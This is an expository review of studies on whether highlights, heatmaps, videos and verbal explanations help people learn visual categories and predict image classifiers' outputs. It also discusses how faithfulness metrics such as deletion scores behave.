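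*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) replaces marks with short videos in which a picture from one category gradually turns into one from the other. The program averages numerical summaries of the pictures in each category, then adds the difference between the two averages to the summary of a single picture. An image generator redraws the picture to match. After three minutes of study, people who had watched the videos told Monarch from Viceroy butterflies with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for people who had seen only ordinary photographs. For simulated images of two kinds of black hole, the scores were 90.8% and 78.6%. Videos from the best competing method did not help. Each group had only ten people, but both gains were statistically significant.

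A highlight shows where to look on the butterfly, and the video also shows what changes there. That may be why the gain on butterflies was so much larger than the 2 points Mac Aodha and colleagues found, although their participants had to learn five species rather than two.

### Explanations in words

Teachers usually point out features in words. *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning* (Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky) studies this technique with rocks, whose categories have fuzzy boundaries and many relevant features. The technique requires someone who can describe the features, and experts often can't.

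Hegdé and Bart (2018), in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom*, trained their own experts to study this problem. They generated "digital embryos", grey three-dimensional blobs in two categories, P and Q, that differ subtly in shape. People learned the categories from feedback alone, in about 760 trials on average. These new experts then classified more embryos and wrote an explanation for each decision. Four novices had to classify the same embryos, with a labelled example of each category shown alongside.

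Without help, the novices performed at chance. The experts' explanations raised their accuracy modestly but significantly. The experts' decisions alone raised it more, and adding explanations to the decisions did not raise it further. When Hegdé and Bart told the novices that the same material came from other novices, the novices' accuracy fell back to chance, so trust in the source mattered a great deal.

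Explanations that named a particular place worked better than those that described the whole object. Novices were right 78% of the time with "Triangle at the end of the neck vein is shadowy for Q" but never with "P is smooth, dark and curvy". Neither experts nor novices could tell in advance which explanations would work. Experts rated some useless explanations 93 or higher out of 100, and novices often rated an explanation as perfectly understandable even when it led them to the wrong answer.

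The comparison of local with global explanations is weaker than it looks. In three of the five published examples of bad explanations, including the "smooth, dark and curvy" one, the expert had misclassified the embryo, so a novice who followed the explanation would have been wrong too. All five good examples came from correct decisions. The explanation also stayed on the screen while novices classified the embryo it described, and one of the good examples leaked the expert's answer by stating that the embryo was more similar to P. The experiment didn't test whether novices could classify further embryos on their own.

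In *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared visual explanations, such as "black white stripes" for a zebra, with conceptual ones, such as describing a sofa as a kind of chair. They asked 62 people to explain the labels of 160 pictures of familiar things as if to a young child. People whose gaze wandered over the whole picture wrote more visual explanations, while those who concentrated on the main object wrote more conceptual ones. Two computer-vision experts rated the visual explanations as better for teaching someone who doesn't know the category. Another 124 people, who did know the categories, were better at guessing the label from the text alone when the explanation was conceptual.

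Nobody in this study learned a category, so the only evidence that visual explanations have an advantage for beginners is two experts' opinions, and Hegdé and Bart's experts were poor judges of this. Conceptual explanations do have an advantage, but it is of little use for predicting a classifier's behaviour. Being told "a kind of chair" helps a reader guess the word "sofa", whereas someone reading a classifier's explanation already has the list of labels and needs to know what in the picture leads to each one.

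### Leaving out what doesn't matter

An explanation can also mention too much. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, tested two ways of shortening one. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, grows in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the explanation can drop that condition, which they call removal. It can also replace "water" and "mud" with the single value "water or mud", which they call clustering. A simplification $m$ is acceptable if

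$$m(AS(P \cup F)) = AS(m(P) \cup m(F))$$

for every case $F$ in the set, where $P$ is the list of rules and $AS$ stands for the conclusions that follow. In words, simplifying the conclusions must give the same result as reasoning from the simplified rules and facts.

The analysis covered 99 people, who learned about flowers, mushrooms and cacti described in tables of attributes. For each kind they saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without any. People who had seen clustered explanations were significantly more accurate than people who had seen the full ones. Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. The group with both clustering and removal answered faster than the groups with full or merely clustered explanations. Saribatur and colleagues credit removal for the speed, but the 15 people with removal alone were not significantly faster than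 the group with full explanations. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment can't show how much any of them helped.

Removing a feature that all the examples share can also mislead people when a new case lacks it. The spiky leaves are irrelevant only because every flower in the set has them, so someone who learned the shortened rule would wrongly expect a scent from a smooth-leaved flower with a large head in a muddy habitat. A heatmap that leaves out a feature common to all the training photographs could mislead people in the same way.

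### From the true category to the classifier's

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the task decision boundary, which gives the true label $f(x)$ of each input, from the model decision boundary, which gives the classifier's output $g(x)$. The experiments with butterflies, scans and birds measured how well people learned $f$, whereas forward simulation measures how well they know $g$.

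How much carries over depends on the classifier's accuracy. Suppose there are two categories, the classifier is right on a share $p$ of the pictures, and a person who has learned the true categories is right on a share $q$. If their mistakes are unrelated and the person simply expects the classifier to agree, the prediction is correct when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

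With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, teaching that raises $q$ from 60% to 80% raises $A$ from 58% to 74%, which is most of the gain in $q$. Learning the category is therefore a good start towards predicting an accurate classifier of things people don't know, such as the leaves in one of Colin and colleagues' experiments. On a balanced test set, where the classifier is right on half the images ($p$ is 50%), the same teaching would not raise $A$, because $A$ is 50% whatever the value of $q$.

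To do better, people have to learn where the classifier goes wrong, but Mac Aodha and colleagues' method hides its mistakes. They removed training pictures that even their best hypothesis, built on the network's own features, could not sort correctly, and they computed every highlight for the true label. They would probably have removed a picture of a husky on snow that the network called "wolf". To teach people to predict the network, a program would keep such pictures, give "wolf" as the answer and highlight the evidence for "wolf". Learners could then pick up the network's rule about snow as they would any other.

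The *DIFFusion* videos show how teaching material can mislead people about a category but still help them predict a classifier. When the program turned photographs of a grass from dry places into photographs of one from humid places, it changed the background more than the plant. Someone who learned from those videos might misidentify the grass in a garden, but could predict quite well a classifier that had learned from the same photographs to rely on the background. If a classifier's errors follow no pattern that people can see, highlighting features won't teach people to predict them.

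## Heatmaps and what a network will say about a new photograph

Highlights can teach people to recognise a true category when its features are easy to mark. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps can also teach people to predict a network's outputs, including its mistakes. Participants studied example photographs with the network's outputs, then judged whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Those who had seen heatmaps on the examples did better, but on average they judged less than one more photograph in 14 correctly.

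### Tracing a score back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. The method starts with the network's score for a label, such as "horse". It divides this score among the units in the layer below, then among the units in the layer below that, until every pixel has a share. Bach and colleagues call a unit's share its relevance, and they require the shares in every layer to add up to the original score:

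$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the score for picture $x$, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 consists of the pixels. In practice, the network's constant terms absorb some of the total relevance.

In the simplest version, each unit passes its relevance down in proportion to what the units below contributed to it. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 received contributions of 3, 2 and −4, which add up to 1. It then passes down shares of 3, 2 and −4. These are much larger than the relevance they came from, and they would grow without limit if the contributions came closer to cancelling out. Alqaraawi and colleagues used a version that treats positive and negative contributions separately:

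$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}}\right), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

The left side is the relevance that unit $j$ passes to unit $i$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ is $z_{ij}$, and $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the totals of the positive and negative contributions to $j$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the values in the experiment, the three shares become 1.2, 0.8 and −1, which still add up to 1. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign, which makes their $\beta$ equal to −1.)

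The heatmap colours pixels red if they count towards the label and blue if they count against it. In one of the study's illustrations, the network correctly predicts a train, and the red area covers the rails. In another, it wrongly predicts a train, and the red area covers edges that look like rails. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the network relies on rails.

### Cats, horses and 14 new photographs

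The network detected 20 kinds of object. It scored each kind between 0 and 1 and reported those whose scores passed a threshold. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose not to train it to the best possible accuracy because they wanted to study how people understand its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

They recruited 64 people with technical backgrounds and divided them into four groups. Everyone saw the same 12 example photographs with each test photograph, all similar to it by the network's own measure. The network had correctly recognised the animal in six of the examples, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. One group saw heatmaps on the examples, another saw bar charts of the network's ten highest scores, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Nobody saw a heatmap of a test photograph, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answer. Participants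 earned £8 plus 50p for each correct prediction.

People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and corresponds to a utility score of 1.10. The bar charts had no significant effect. Neither the heatmaps nor the bar charts changed how confident people felt.

The gain came mostly on photographs the network misclassified. The study reports accuracy on each type of photograph for all participants combined. It also reports accuracy on the two types of mistake for what appear to be the groups with heatmaps. The other figures in this table are calculated from these.

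| Type of test photograph | Number | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal present, network reported it | 6 | about 80% | about 79% |
| Animal present, network missed it | 4 | 43.8% | about 30% |
| Animal absent, network reported it | 4 | 49.2% | about 45% |

These scores can be compared with those of two simple strategies. A person who assumed that the network was always correct would be right on 6 of the 14 photographs, or 43%. Participants' answers matched this assumption 67% of the time, which is why they did worse than chance on the network's mistakes. A person who always answered "recognised" would be right on 10 photographs, or 71%, and would beat the average in both groups. This strategy works only because the test included no photographs in which the network correctly detected no animal.

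Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about individual types of photograph, partly for this reason and partly because they did not fully vary the order of the tasks. They chose photographs with middling scores. In pilot studies, people found high-scoring photographs easy to predict and those near the threshold almost impossible, so the heatmaps might help less across a full range of photographs.

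### Noticing a feature without being able to use it

Before each prediction, participants listed two or three features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into features with a location on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour or blur. Features with a location made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw heatmaps and 54.6% from people who didn't. For horses, people who saw heatmaps named the legs, outline, tail and belly much more often, and the background and colour less often.

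So the heatmaps strongly affected what people noticed. But the measure doesn't show whether the network relied on the features people named. It also counts trees behind a horse as a general attribute, even though a heatmap can mark trees.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing these features helped so little with prediction. Someone who knows that a horse's legs matter still doesn't know whether hiding them would lower the score by 0.1 or by 0.6, or whether the legs matter only when the tail is also visible. The "and" in Rosedahl and colleagues' instructions supplied this kind of information. The new photograph may also show the legs from another angle or at another size. And the network may respond to brightness or contrast, which a heatmap can't mark because they are properties of the whole picture. People who concentrate on the marked parts might even pay less attention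 to these properties.

Another difficulty is that when the network failed to recognise an animal, the heatmap usually marked very little, so it didn't show which missing features would have made the difference. A heatmap can sometimes mark an absence. In one of Bach and colleagues' examples with handwritten digits, the blank area where a 6 would have its left-hand curve counts as evidence for a 2. But a horse's tail has no fixed place in a photograph. Still, the largest gain in the table above was on animals that the network missed, so people may have learned something even from nearly blank heatmaps.

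The researchers recommend also measuring how strongly a feature affects a label in general, such as how much a visible nose matters for "cat". Later work tried something similar for single photographs, using a branching set of heatmaps to show how the network's confidence changes as different regions disappear. People who saw these sets predicted which regions affected the output better than people who saw a single heatmap, but that task is easier than predicting the output itself.

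### Guessing the wrong label

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that heatmaps made people worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes. They used only photographs that the classifier had mislabelled, taken from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels. They told crowd workers the correct label and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options, the other four of which were random ImageNet labels. In one condition, workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made by three methods, with a description of each.

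In the first experiment, workers picked the right option 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without them. Across the two experiments, 150 people gave 3,800 answers, and both differences were statistically significant.

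Shen and Huang also looked at the photographs and sorted them by the probable cause of the mistake. In the second experiment, the results were:

| Probable cause of the mistake | Photographs | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like something else | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The classifier relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The classifier relied on only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
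| The classifier labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| ImageNet's own label was wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the first two differences were significant, and the first experiment found harm in the same two groups. Photographs of look-alikes account for nearly all of the overall loss. They were also the easiest to guess without knowing anything about the classifier. If a photograph shows a kit fox and the options are "red fox", "teapot", "harp", "lighthouse" and "school bus", people can choose correctly just by looking at the animal. Heatmaps seem to have interfered with such guesses.

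The result for backgrounds counts more against heatmaps, because heatmaps should be good at revealing a misleading background. In one of these photographs, the classifier output "shower curtain" for a bathroom that may not have had one. A heatmap that marked the rest of the bathroom should have been a strong clue, and workers could see the heatmap while they answered. But this group contained only 18 photographs, and the researchers had to infer the cause of each mistake from the picture.

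Shen and Huang suggest that the heatmaps may not have represented the classifier well enough, particularly where it failed, or that heatmaps may be the wrong format for showing people what matters. They also acknowledge that the five heatmaps on one page may have interfered with one another. Workers earned five cents per photograph with or without heatmaps, so those who saw heatmaps had more to look at for the same pay and may have hurried.

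These workers, unlike Alqaraawi and colleagues' participants, had no set of examples from which to learn how the classifier treated one kind of object. Each photograph involved a new mistake, often with new labels. The experiment therefore shows that people had trouble interpreting a heatmap on the spot, but it provides little evidence about what they could learn from a series of them.

### The wider record

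*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of heatmaps, including these. Of the 47 that compared people who had heatmaps with people who had no explanation, 55% found that heatmaps helped, 70% found no effect and 30% found that they did harm. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some studies found more than one of these results.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can count in several groups. Shen and Huang's second experiment counts as a harm, because heatmaps lowered accuracy overall, and also as a null result, because they made no significant difference for some causes of error. A study that found a benefit overall and a harm in a single condition would count equally towards both groups. The 55% is therefore the share of studies that found a benefit somewhere, and the share in which heatmaps helped overall can't be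 higher. Müller also included studies regardless of quality, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis.

The results depended heavily on the task. When people had to predict a network's output, no study found a consistent benefit. Two found that heatmaps didn't help, Shen and Huang found that they did harm, and several others found benefits only under certain conditions. This group excludes Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, which Müller classified as one about predicting whether the network would be accurate. But their participants did predict an output, "recognised" or "not recognised", so the study could reasonably count as an exception, though a weak one because the gain was small.

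Heatmaps helped most consistently in tasks where people looked for a bias in the network, such as reliance on snow to recognise wolves. People who saw heatmaps noticed such biases more often and were better at predicting the network's mistakes on pictures where the bias mattered. Müller's explanation is that a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not how the network interprets it. The location is enough to reveal the problem when the heatmap marks the snow behind a husky, but when it marks a fox's face, the viewer still doesn't know which detail led to "red fox" instead of "kit fox". Colin and colleagues' experiment with three classifiers, one of which confused two kinds of fox, fits this explanation.

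This seems to conflict with Shen and Huang's finding that heatmaps did harm when the classifier had relied on the background. The difference may be that studies of bias often involve a single bias, sometimes planted by the researchers, that recurs across pictures, so people can learn it as a short rule and apply it to the next photograph. Shen and Huang's workers could not do this when the background was a bathroom in one photograph and something unrelated in the next.

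Even a repeated bias can be hard to see in a heatmap. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes a test in which 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied more on the content of a picture or on a caption within it. The network relied far more on the content in every case. People were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Some heatmaps led them to think that the caption mattered more. Both the content and the caption were plainly visible, so the difficulty was in judging their relative importance, which is one of the things Alqaraawi and colleagues also think heatmaps fail to convey.

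Müller also found that when people's task was about the network, heatmaps usually helped more with its mistakes than with its correct outputs. On correct outputs, heatmaps often made no difference or did harm. Alqaraawi and colleagues' results were similar in that heatmaps brought almost no gain on animals the network recognised, but a gain of about 14 points on those it missed.

### Whether more accurate heatmaps would help

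A heatmap can misrepresent the network, and Shen and Huang thought this might explain their results. Yet in the studies Müller reviewed, heatmap quality usually had little effect. For example, people who estimated ages from photographs of faces did equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. Müller suspects that quality matters only when the task depends on knowing where to look.

Baer and colleagues' experiment with noisy curves supports this, since accuracy fell as the heatmaps moved away from the stretch that mattered:

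| Overlap between the heatmap and the true feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so it isn't clear whether small inaccuracies do any harm. People were already close to guessing at 70% overlap, so a further drop to 55% made little difference. Every group had heatmaps, so the experiment can't show how much they helped compared with no explanation.

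More accurate heatmaps would probably have improved some of the earlier results, but Baer and colleagues' first row suggests a limit to how much accuracy helps. The group given fully correct heatmaps averaged reliably above chance by the seventh of 20 practice trials, so the people who benefited seem to have done so quickly. But although the heatmaps had shown all 51 people the right place to look, only 14 could correctly describe what decided the output, and 31 described something else, such as the overall trend of the curve.

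Developers also can't rely on automatic quality scores to find the heatmaps that help people most. Baer and colleagues cite a study by Kares and colleagues that compared three heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs, using users' ratings, users' performance on tasks and automatic scores. The best method differed depending on the measure.

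## Heatmaps tested on huskies, leaves and foxes

The most useful heatmap method can depend on the classifier as well as the measure. Colin and colleagues gave people heatmaps from six methods to help them learn to predict the behaviour of three image classifiers. The best method for the first classifier was only average for the second, and no method helped with the third. The researchers explain this failure by arguing that heatmaps show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that heatmaps helped with the first two classifiers.

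### Three classifiers and 21 predictions

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. Colin and colleagues rebuilt it using the same network design as the original demonstration, InceptionV1, and a similar set of photographs. The network had mislabelled half of the photographs that participants saw, so a participant who only named the animals would score 50%.

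The second classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae (birches and their relatives) and Celastraceae (spindle trees and theirs), a kind of problem palaeobotanists face. The researchers picked two families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants would need finer features, such as the veins or the leaf's edge. They didn't balance correct and incorrect outputs here, because they expected participants to know nothing about the families. A participant could therefore do well just by learning to recognise the families, as in the butterfly lessons.

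The third was ResNet50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. It mixes up kit foxes and red foxes so often that the researchers could fill half the set with its mistakes.

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes. Each person worked with one classifier in one condition. They studied five photographs with the network's outputs, then predicted its output on seven new ones. They went through this cycle three times, for a total of 15 training photographs and 21 predictions. The researchers hid the true labels because they thought seeing them could bias people. Six groups saw heatmaps on the training photographs, with a different method for each group. A seventh saw the control map, which marks conspicuous parts of a photograph without using the classifier, and the baseline group saw no map. No group had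 maps during the tests. Of the 1,150 participants, 723 passed the screening, or about 30 per condition.

### Six ways of making a heatmap

All six methods start from the network's score for a label and work out how much each part of the photograph matters to it.

- **Saliency** measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Mathematically, this is the gradient of the score.
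- **Gradient × Input** multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient over a series of pictures that fade from a blank image into the photograph, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- **SmoothGrad** computes the saliency map for many copies of the photograph with random noise added, and averages the maps.
- **Grad-CAM** adds up the grids in the network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its influence on the score. The result is a smooth patch over a broad area, much like the highlights in Mac Aodha and colleagues' lessons.
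- **Occlusion** covers one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the score falls.

These methods can disagree even about a very simple classifier. Suppose a picture has two pixels, a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and the classifier's score is 3a + b. Saliency gives a 3 and b 1, so a looks more important. Gradient × Input gives them 0.3 and 0.9, so b looks more important. Both maps are correct, because Saliency measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel and Gradient × Input measures how much each pixel contributed to it.

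### Gains on two classifiers and none on the third

On the huskies, the Grad-CAM group predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the outputs in the three tests, and the baseline group 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%. This gives

$$\text{utility} = \frac{(77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1)/3}{(55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9)/3} = \frac{82.5}{61.6} = 1.34.$$

Colin and colleagues calculate the utility score by dividing the accuracies after each test and taking the area under the curve of the three ratios, but dividing the averages gives almost the same numbers. The table shows average accuracy over the three tests, with the published utility score in brackets. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than the baseline.

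| Training condition | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no map) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13)* | 60.0% (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11)* | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20)* | 85.0% (1.13)* | 55.6% (0.93) |
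| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22)* | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |

The husky result is the clearest success for heatmaps in this kind of test. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points, and most of the gain appeared after five photographs, as we would expect if people learned a short rule that was easy to apply once noticed. The baseline group also scored above 50%, so some people probably found the rule without help. Closer attention can't explain the gain, because the group with the control map did slightly worse than the group with no map.

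On the leaves, the three significant gains were between 8 and 10 points. Their utility scores were lower than Grad-CAM's 1.34 on the huskies partly because the baseline group already predicted 75.2% of the leaf outputs, so the highest possible score was 1.33. On the huskies it was 1.62. The best leaf result removed 40% of the baseline group's errors, not so far behind the 54% removed by the best husky result.

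The baseline group was right 70% of the time after seeing five leaves, which is surprising because the researchers had chosen leaves as a task that untrained people would find very hard. Since this test set wasn't balanced, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from learning about the network rather than about leaves.

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six methods. It is the only one with a significant gain on both classifiers, but Grad-CAM has a higher average utility across the two (1.22 compared with about 1.17). On the leaves, Integrated Gradients had a significant gain and Grad-CAM did not, although they differed by less than one point. The experiment provides much stronger evidence that heatmaps helped than it does for a ranking of the methods.

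With the foxes, the best method beat the baseline by 0.1 percentage points, and the other five scored below the baseline. The six methods averaged 56.7%, about the same as the control map, which contained no information about the network. None of these differences was significant.

The researchers also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, because the control map lowered accuracy. The evidence is weak. The control group's accuracy was 3 points below the baseline on the huskies and 4 points below on the foxes, but 1.6 points above it on the leaves.

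Groups of 30 people are small for detecting differences of this size. With 21 answers per person, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is at least 5 points, and larger if some people are better at the task than others. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit on the foxes, though the scores show no sign of one.

Longer training might have produced one. Over the three tests, SmoothGrad's fox scores rose from 50.3% to 55.0% to 61.4%, and Gradient × Input's rose from 50.0% to 62.6%, which put both above the baseline group's 58.8% in the last test. But the control group, whose maps ignored the network, fell from 60.7% to 48.5%. Such maps should hardly make people steadily worse, so swings of about 12 points may be mostly noise. Still, fifteen photographs in a few minutes is very little practice. Thibaut and Gelaes's students had 40 to 240 trials to learn categories of cartoon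 animals.

Participants also had only two labels to choose from, although ResNet50 has 1,000. The researchers limited the choice to keep the task manageable, and argue that any larger problem can be turned into one label against all the rest. In that form, though, a person can predict that the network will mislabel a fox without knowing which label it will assign instead.

InceptionV1 and ResNet50 are designs from the mid-2010s, and nobody knows how the same participants would have done with a current network. Newer networks aren't necessarily easier to explain. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2025), a thesis by one of the researchers on this experiment, reports that as networks became more accurate, their heatmaps agreed less with maps of what people consider important.

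### Whether the heatmaps misrepresented the network

Colin and colleagues considered three reasons for the failure on the foxes. The most obvious is that the heatmaps were unfaithful, meaning that what they marked as important didn't drive the network's output. People can't learn the network's rule from a map that marks the wrong things.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness with a deletion score. A program replaces the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest with some filler, such as black, and records the network's score for the label. It then replaces the next most important pixels, and so on until nothing is left of the photograph. If $x^{(k)}$ is the photograph after $k$ of these steps, the deletion score is roughly the average

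$$D = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\!\left(x^{(k)}\right),$$

and a low value is good, because it means that the score collapsed early. Say the husky network gives a photograph a "wolf" score of 0.9. With a heatmap that marks the snow, four steps might bring the score to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.30. With one that marks the animal, the score might go to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 0.56. The first map is more faithful, even if the second looks more sensible.

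In Colin and colleagues' data, deletion scores, which measure faithfulness, didn't explain the results. Heatmaps were not noticeably less faithful on the foxes than on the huskies and leaves. On the huskies and leaves, some methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful to people. The researchers found this alarming because the field uses such scores to decide which methods are improving. They say on their summary page that making heatmaps more faithful doesn't look like a promising research direction.

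That conclusion depends on the deletion score being a good measure of faithfulness, and there are strong reasons to doubt that it is. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024), two of whose authors also worked on the experiment with the three classifiers, shows that the choice of filler can decide which method wins. In the two-pixel picture, replacing the second pixel with black lowers the score by 0.9, while replacing the first lowers it by only 0.3, so Gradient × Input wins because it ranks the second pixel higher. If the program instead adds the same amount of noise to one pixel at a time, the score moves three times as far for the first pixel as for the second, so the saliency map wins because it ranks the first pixel higher.

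Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the filler is zero, and Saliency and SmoothGrad get it when the filler is uniform noise. They also compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using ResNet50, the network in the fox experiment. The ranking again changed with the filler.

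Picard and colleagues found none of the existing fillers they tried satisfactory. Those that removed more information also produced pictures less like the network's training images, and its score may then fall because the picture is strange. A program that paints in realistic scenery avoids this problem, but it fills the gap with snow whether it removes the husky or the snow behind it, so the evidence the network relies on stays in the picture. They propose a filler made separately for each network, an image that produces almost no response in the layer just before the output. It gave a better compromise than the others but didn't remove the problem.

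A second problem with comparing methods this way is that Grad-CAM and Saliency maps differ in smoothness and in how much of the photograph they cover, as well as in faithfulness, so a simple correlation can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues make this criticism, and their experiment with noisy curves avoids the problem by changing only the position of the highlight. Badly placed highlights lowered both accuracy and the number of people who could describe the rule. 14 of 51 people could describe it with perfect heatmaps and 17 of 51 with 85% overlap, but only 4 of 50 with 70% overlap and 2 of 48 with 55%.

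So faithfulness does matter, at least when the inaccuracies are large. But Baer and colleagues wrongly write that Colin and colleagues' participants could see the explanations while making their predictions. Participants in Baer and colleagues' own study could, and they needed the highlight to find the relevant part of each new curve. People who see heatmaps only during training, and then just have to remember a rule about snow, may cope with a few misplaced ones.

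None of this shows that the fox heatmaps were unfaithful. It means that nobody has a measure good enough to rule it out.

### Whether the heatmaps were too complicated

A heatmap can be faithful but so intricate that people can't make sense of it. Colin and colleagues wanted to measure this intricacy by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce the map. No one can compute this exactly, so they used the size of each map saved as a JPEG instead. A scatter of fine dots produces a larger file than a smooth patch.

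On the huskies, simpler maps were associated with higher utility, and the simplest method was the most useful. The results for the leaves were unclear. All six methods failed on the foxes, but complexity can't explain this because the fox maps were no more complicated than the maps of the other pictures.

The results for the huskies and the leaves may depend on how well the type of map suits the feature. Fel describes how methods that use only the network's outputs, such as Occlusion, tend to produce broad patterns, while gradient-based methods such as Saliency also contain a lot of fine detail. A broad patch is enough to point out snow but may be less useful for leaf veins. The three methods with significant gains on the leaves all produce pixel-by-pixel maps. Six methods and two classifiers are too few to settle this, especially since the methods' scores on the leaves were so close.

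### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

The researchers and Müller favour the explanation that a heatmap leaves out information people need. If it marks the ears on every fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to pointed or rounded tips, a narrow or broad base, or the colour of the fur inside.

Fel also describes a network that identifies the colour of French railway signals with over 90% accuracy. For red, yellow and violet signals, the heatmaps marked the lamps. For white signals that the network had labelled correctly, they marked different places in different pictures, often away from the lamp, and Fel couldn't work out what the network was responding to. Feature visualisation suggested that it might be the frame around the light, a guess he could not have made from the heatmaps.

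Papers that propose other kinds of explanation often start from the same argument. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), for example, treats it as a fundamental problem with heatmaps.

Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. They used LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images and approximates people's judgements of similarity quite well. If the marked parts of kit foxes and red foxes look nearly the same, knowing where to look shouldn't help much. Across all the methods and classifiers, greater similarity correlated strongly with lower utility. Every method had a high similarity score on the foxes. The researchers suggest that above some level of similarity, heatmaps may stop being useful however faithful or simple they are.

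The correlation uses 18 points, one for each combination of method and classifier, but they are far from independent. All six fox points have low utility, so anything else that sets the fox classifier apart from the other two would correlate with utility in much the same way. For example, the network's errors on foxes may not follow any short rule that people can see. Both accounts predict that heatmaps will fail on the foxes, but only the first implies that people would succeed if told what to look for.

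LPIPS is also a rough measure for this purpose because it compares the general appearance of two regions. Two leaves could look alike overall but differ in one small detail that people notice once a heatmap highlights it.

Baer and colleagues' experiment supports part of the argument. Some of their participants, though by no means all, learned the rule from highlights that showed only where to look. This is what we would expect from the attention-weight model of category learning when the difference itself is easy to see.

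*CRAFT* (2022) repeated the test with concept explanations, which are meant to show people what the network is looking at. Utility rose to 1.53 on the huskies but was only 0.87 on the foxes. This makes it harder to believe that people failed on the foxes only because they didn't know what the network was looking at. It doesn't refute that idea, because the concepts may have been the wrong ones or too hard to tell apart.

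Fel also takes seriously a rival explanation, that the problem lies in the network. Two equally accurate networks can rely on very different features, and some of these may be too unfamiliar for people to learn from any explanation. On this view, it would be better to train networks to use features more like the ones people use. Fel and his colleagues trained networks to base their outputs on the regions that people had marked as important, and the networks became both more accurate and more similar to people. To find out whether this training also makes a network easier to predict, researchers could run the fox test on an ordinary network and a retrained one, using the same heatmap method for both.

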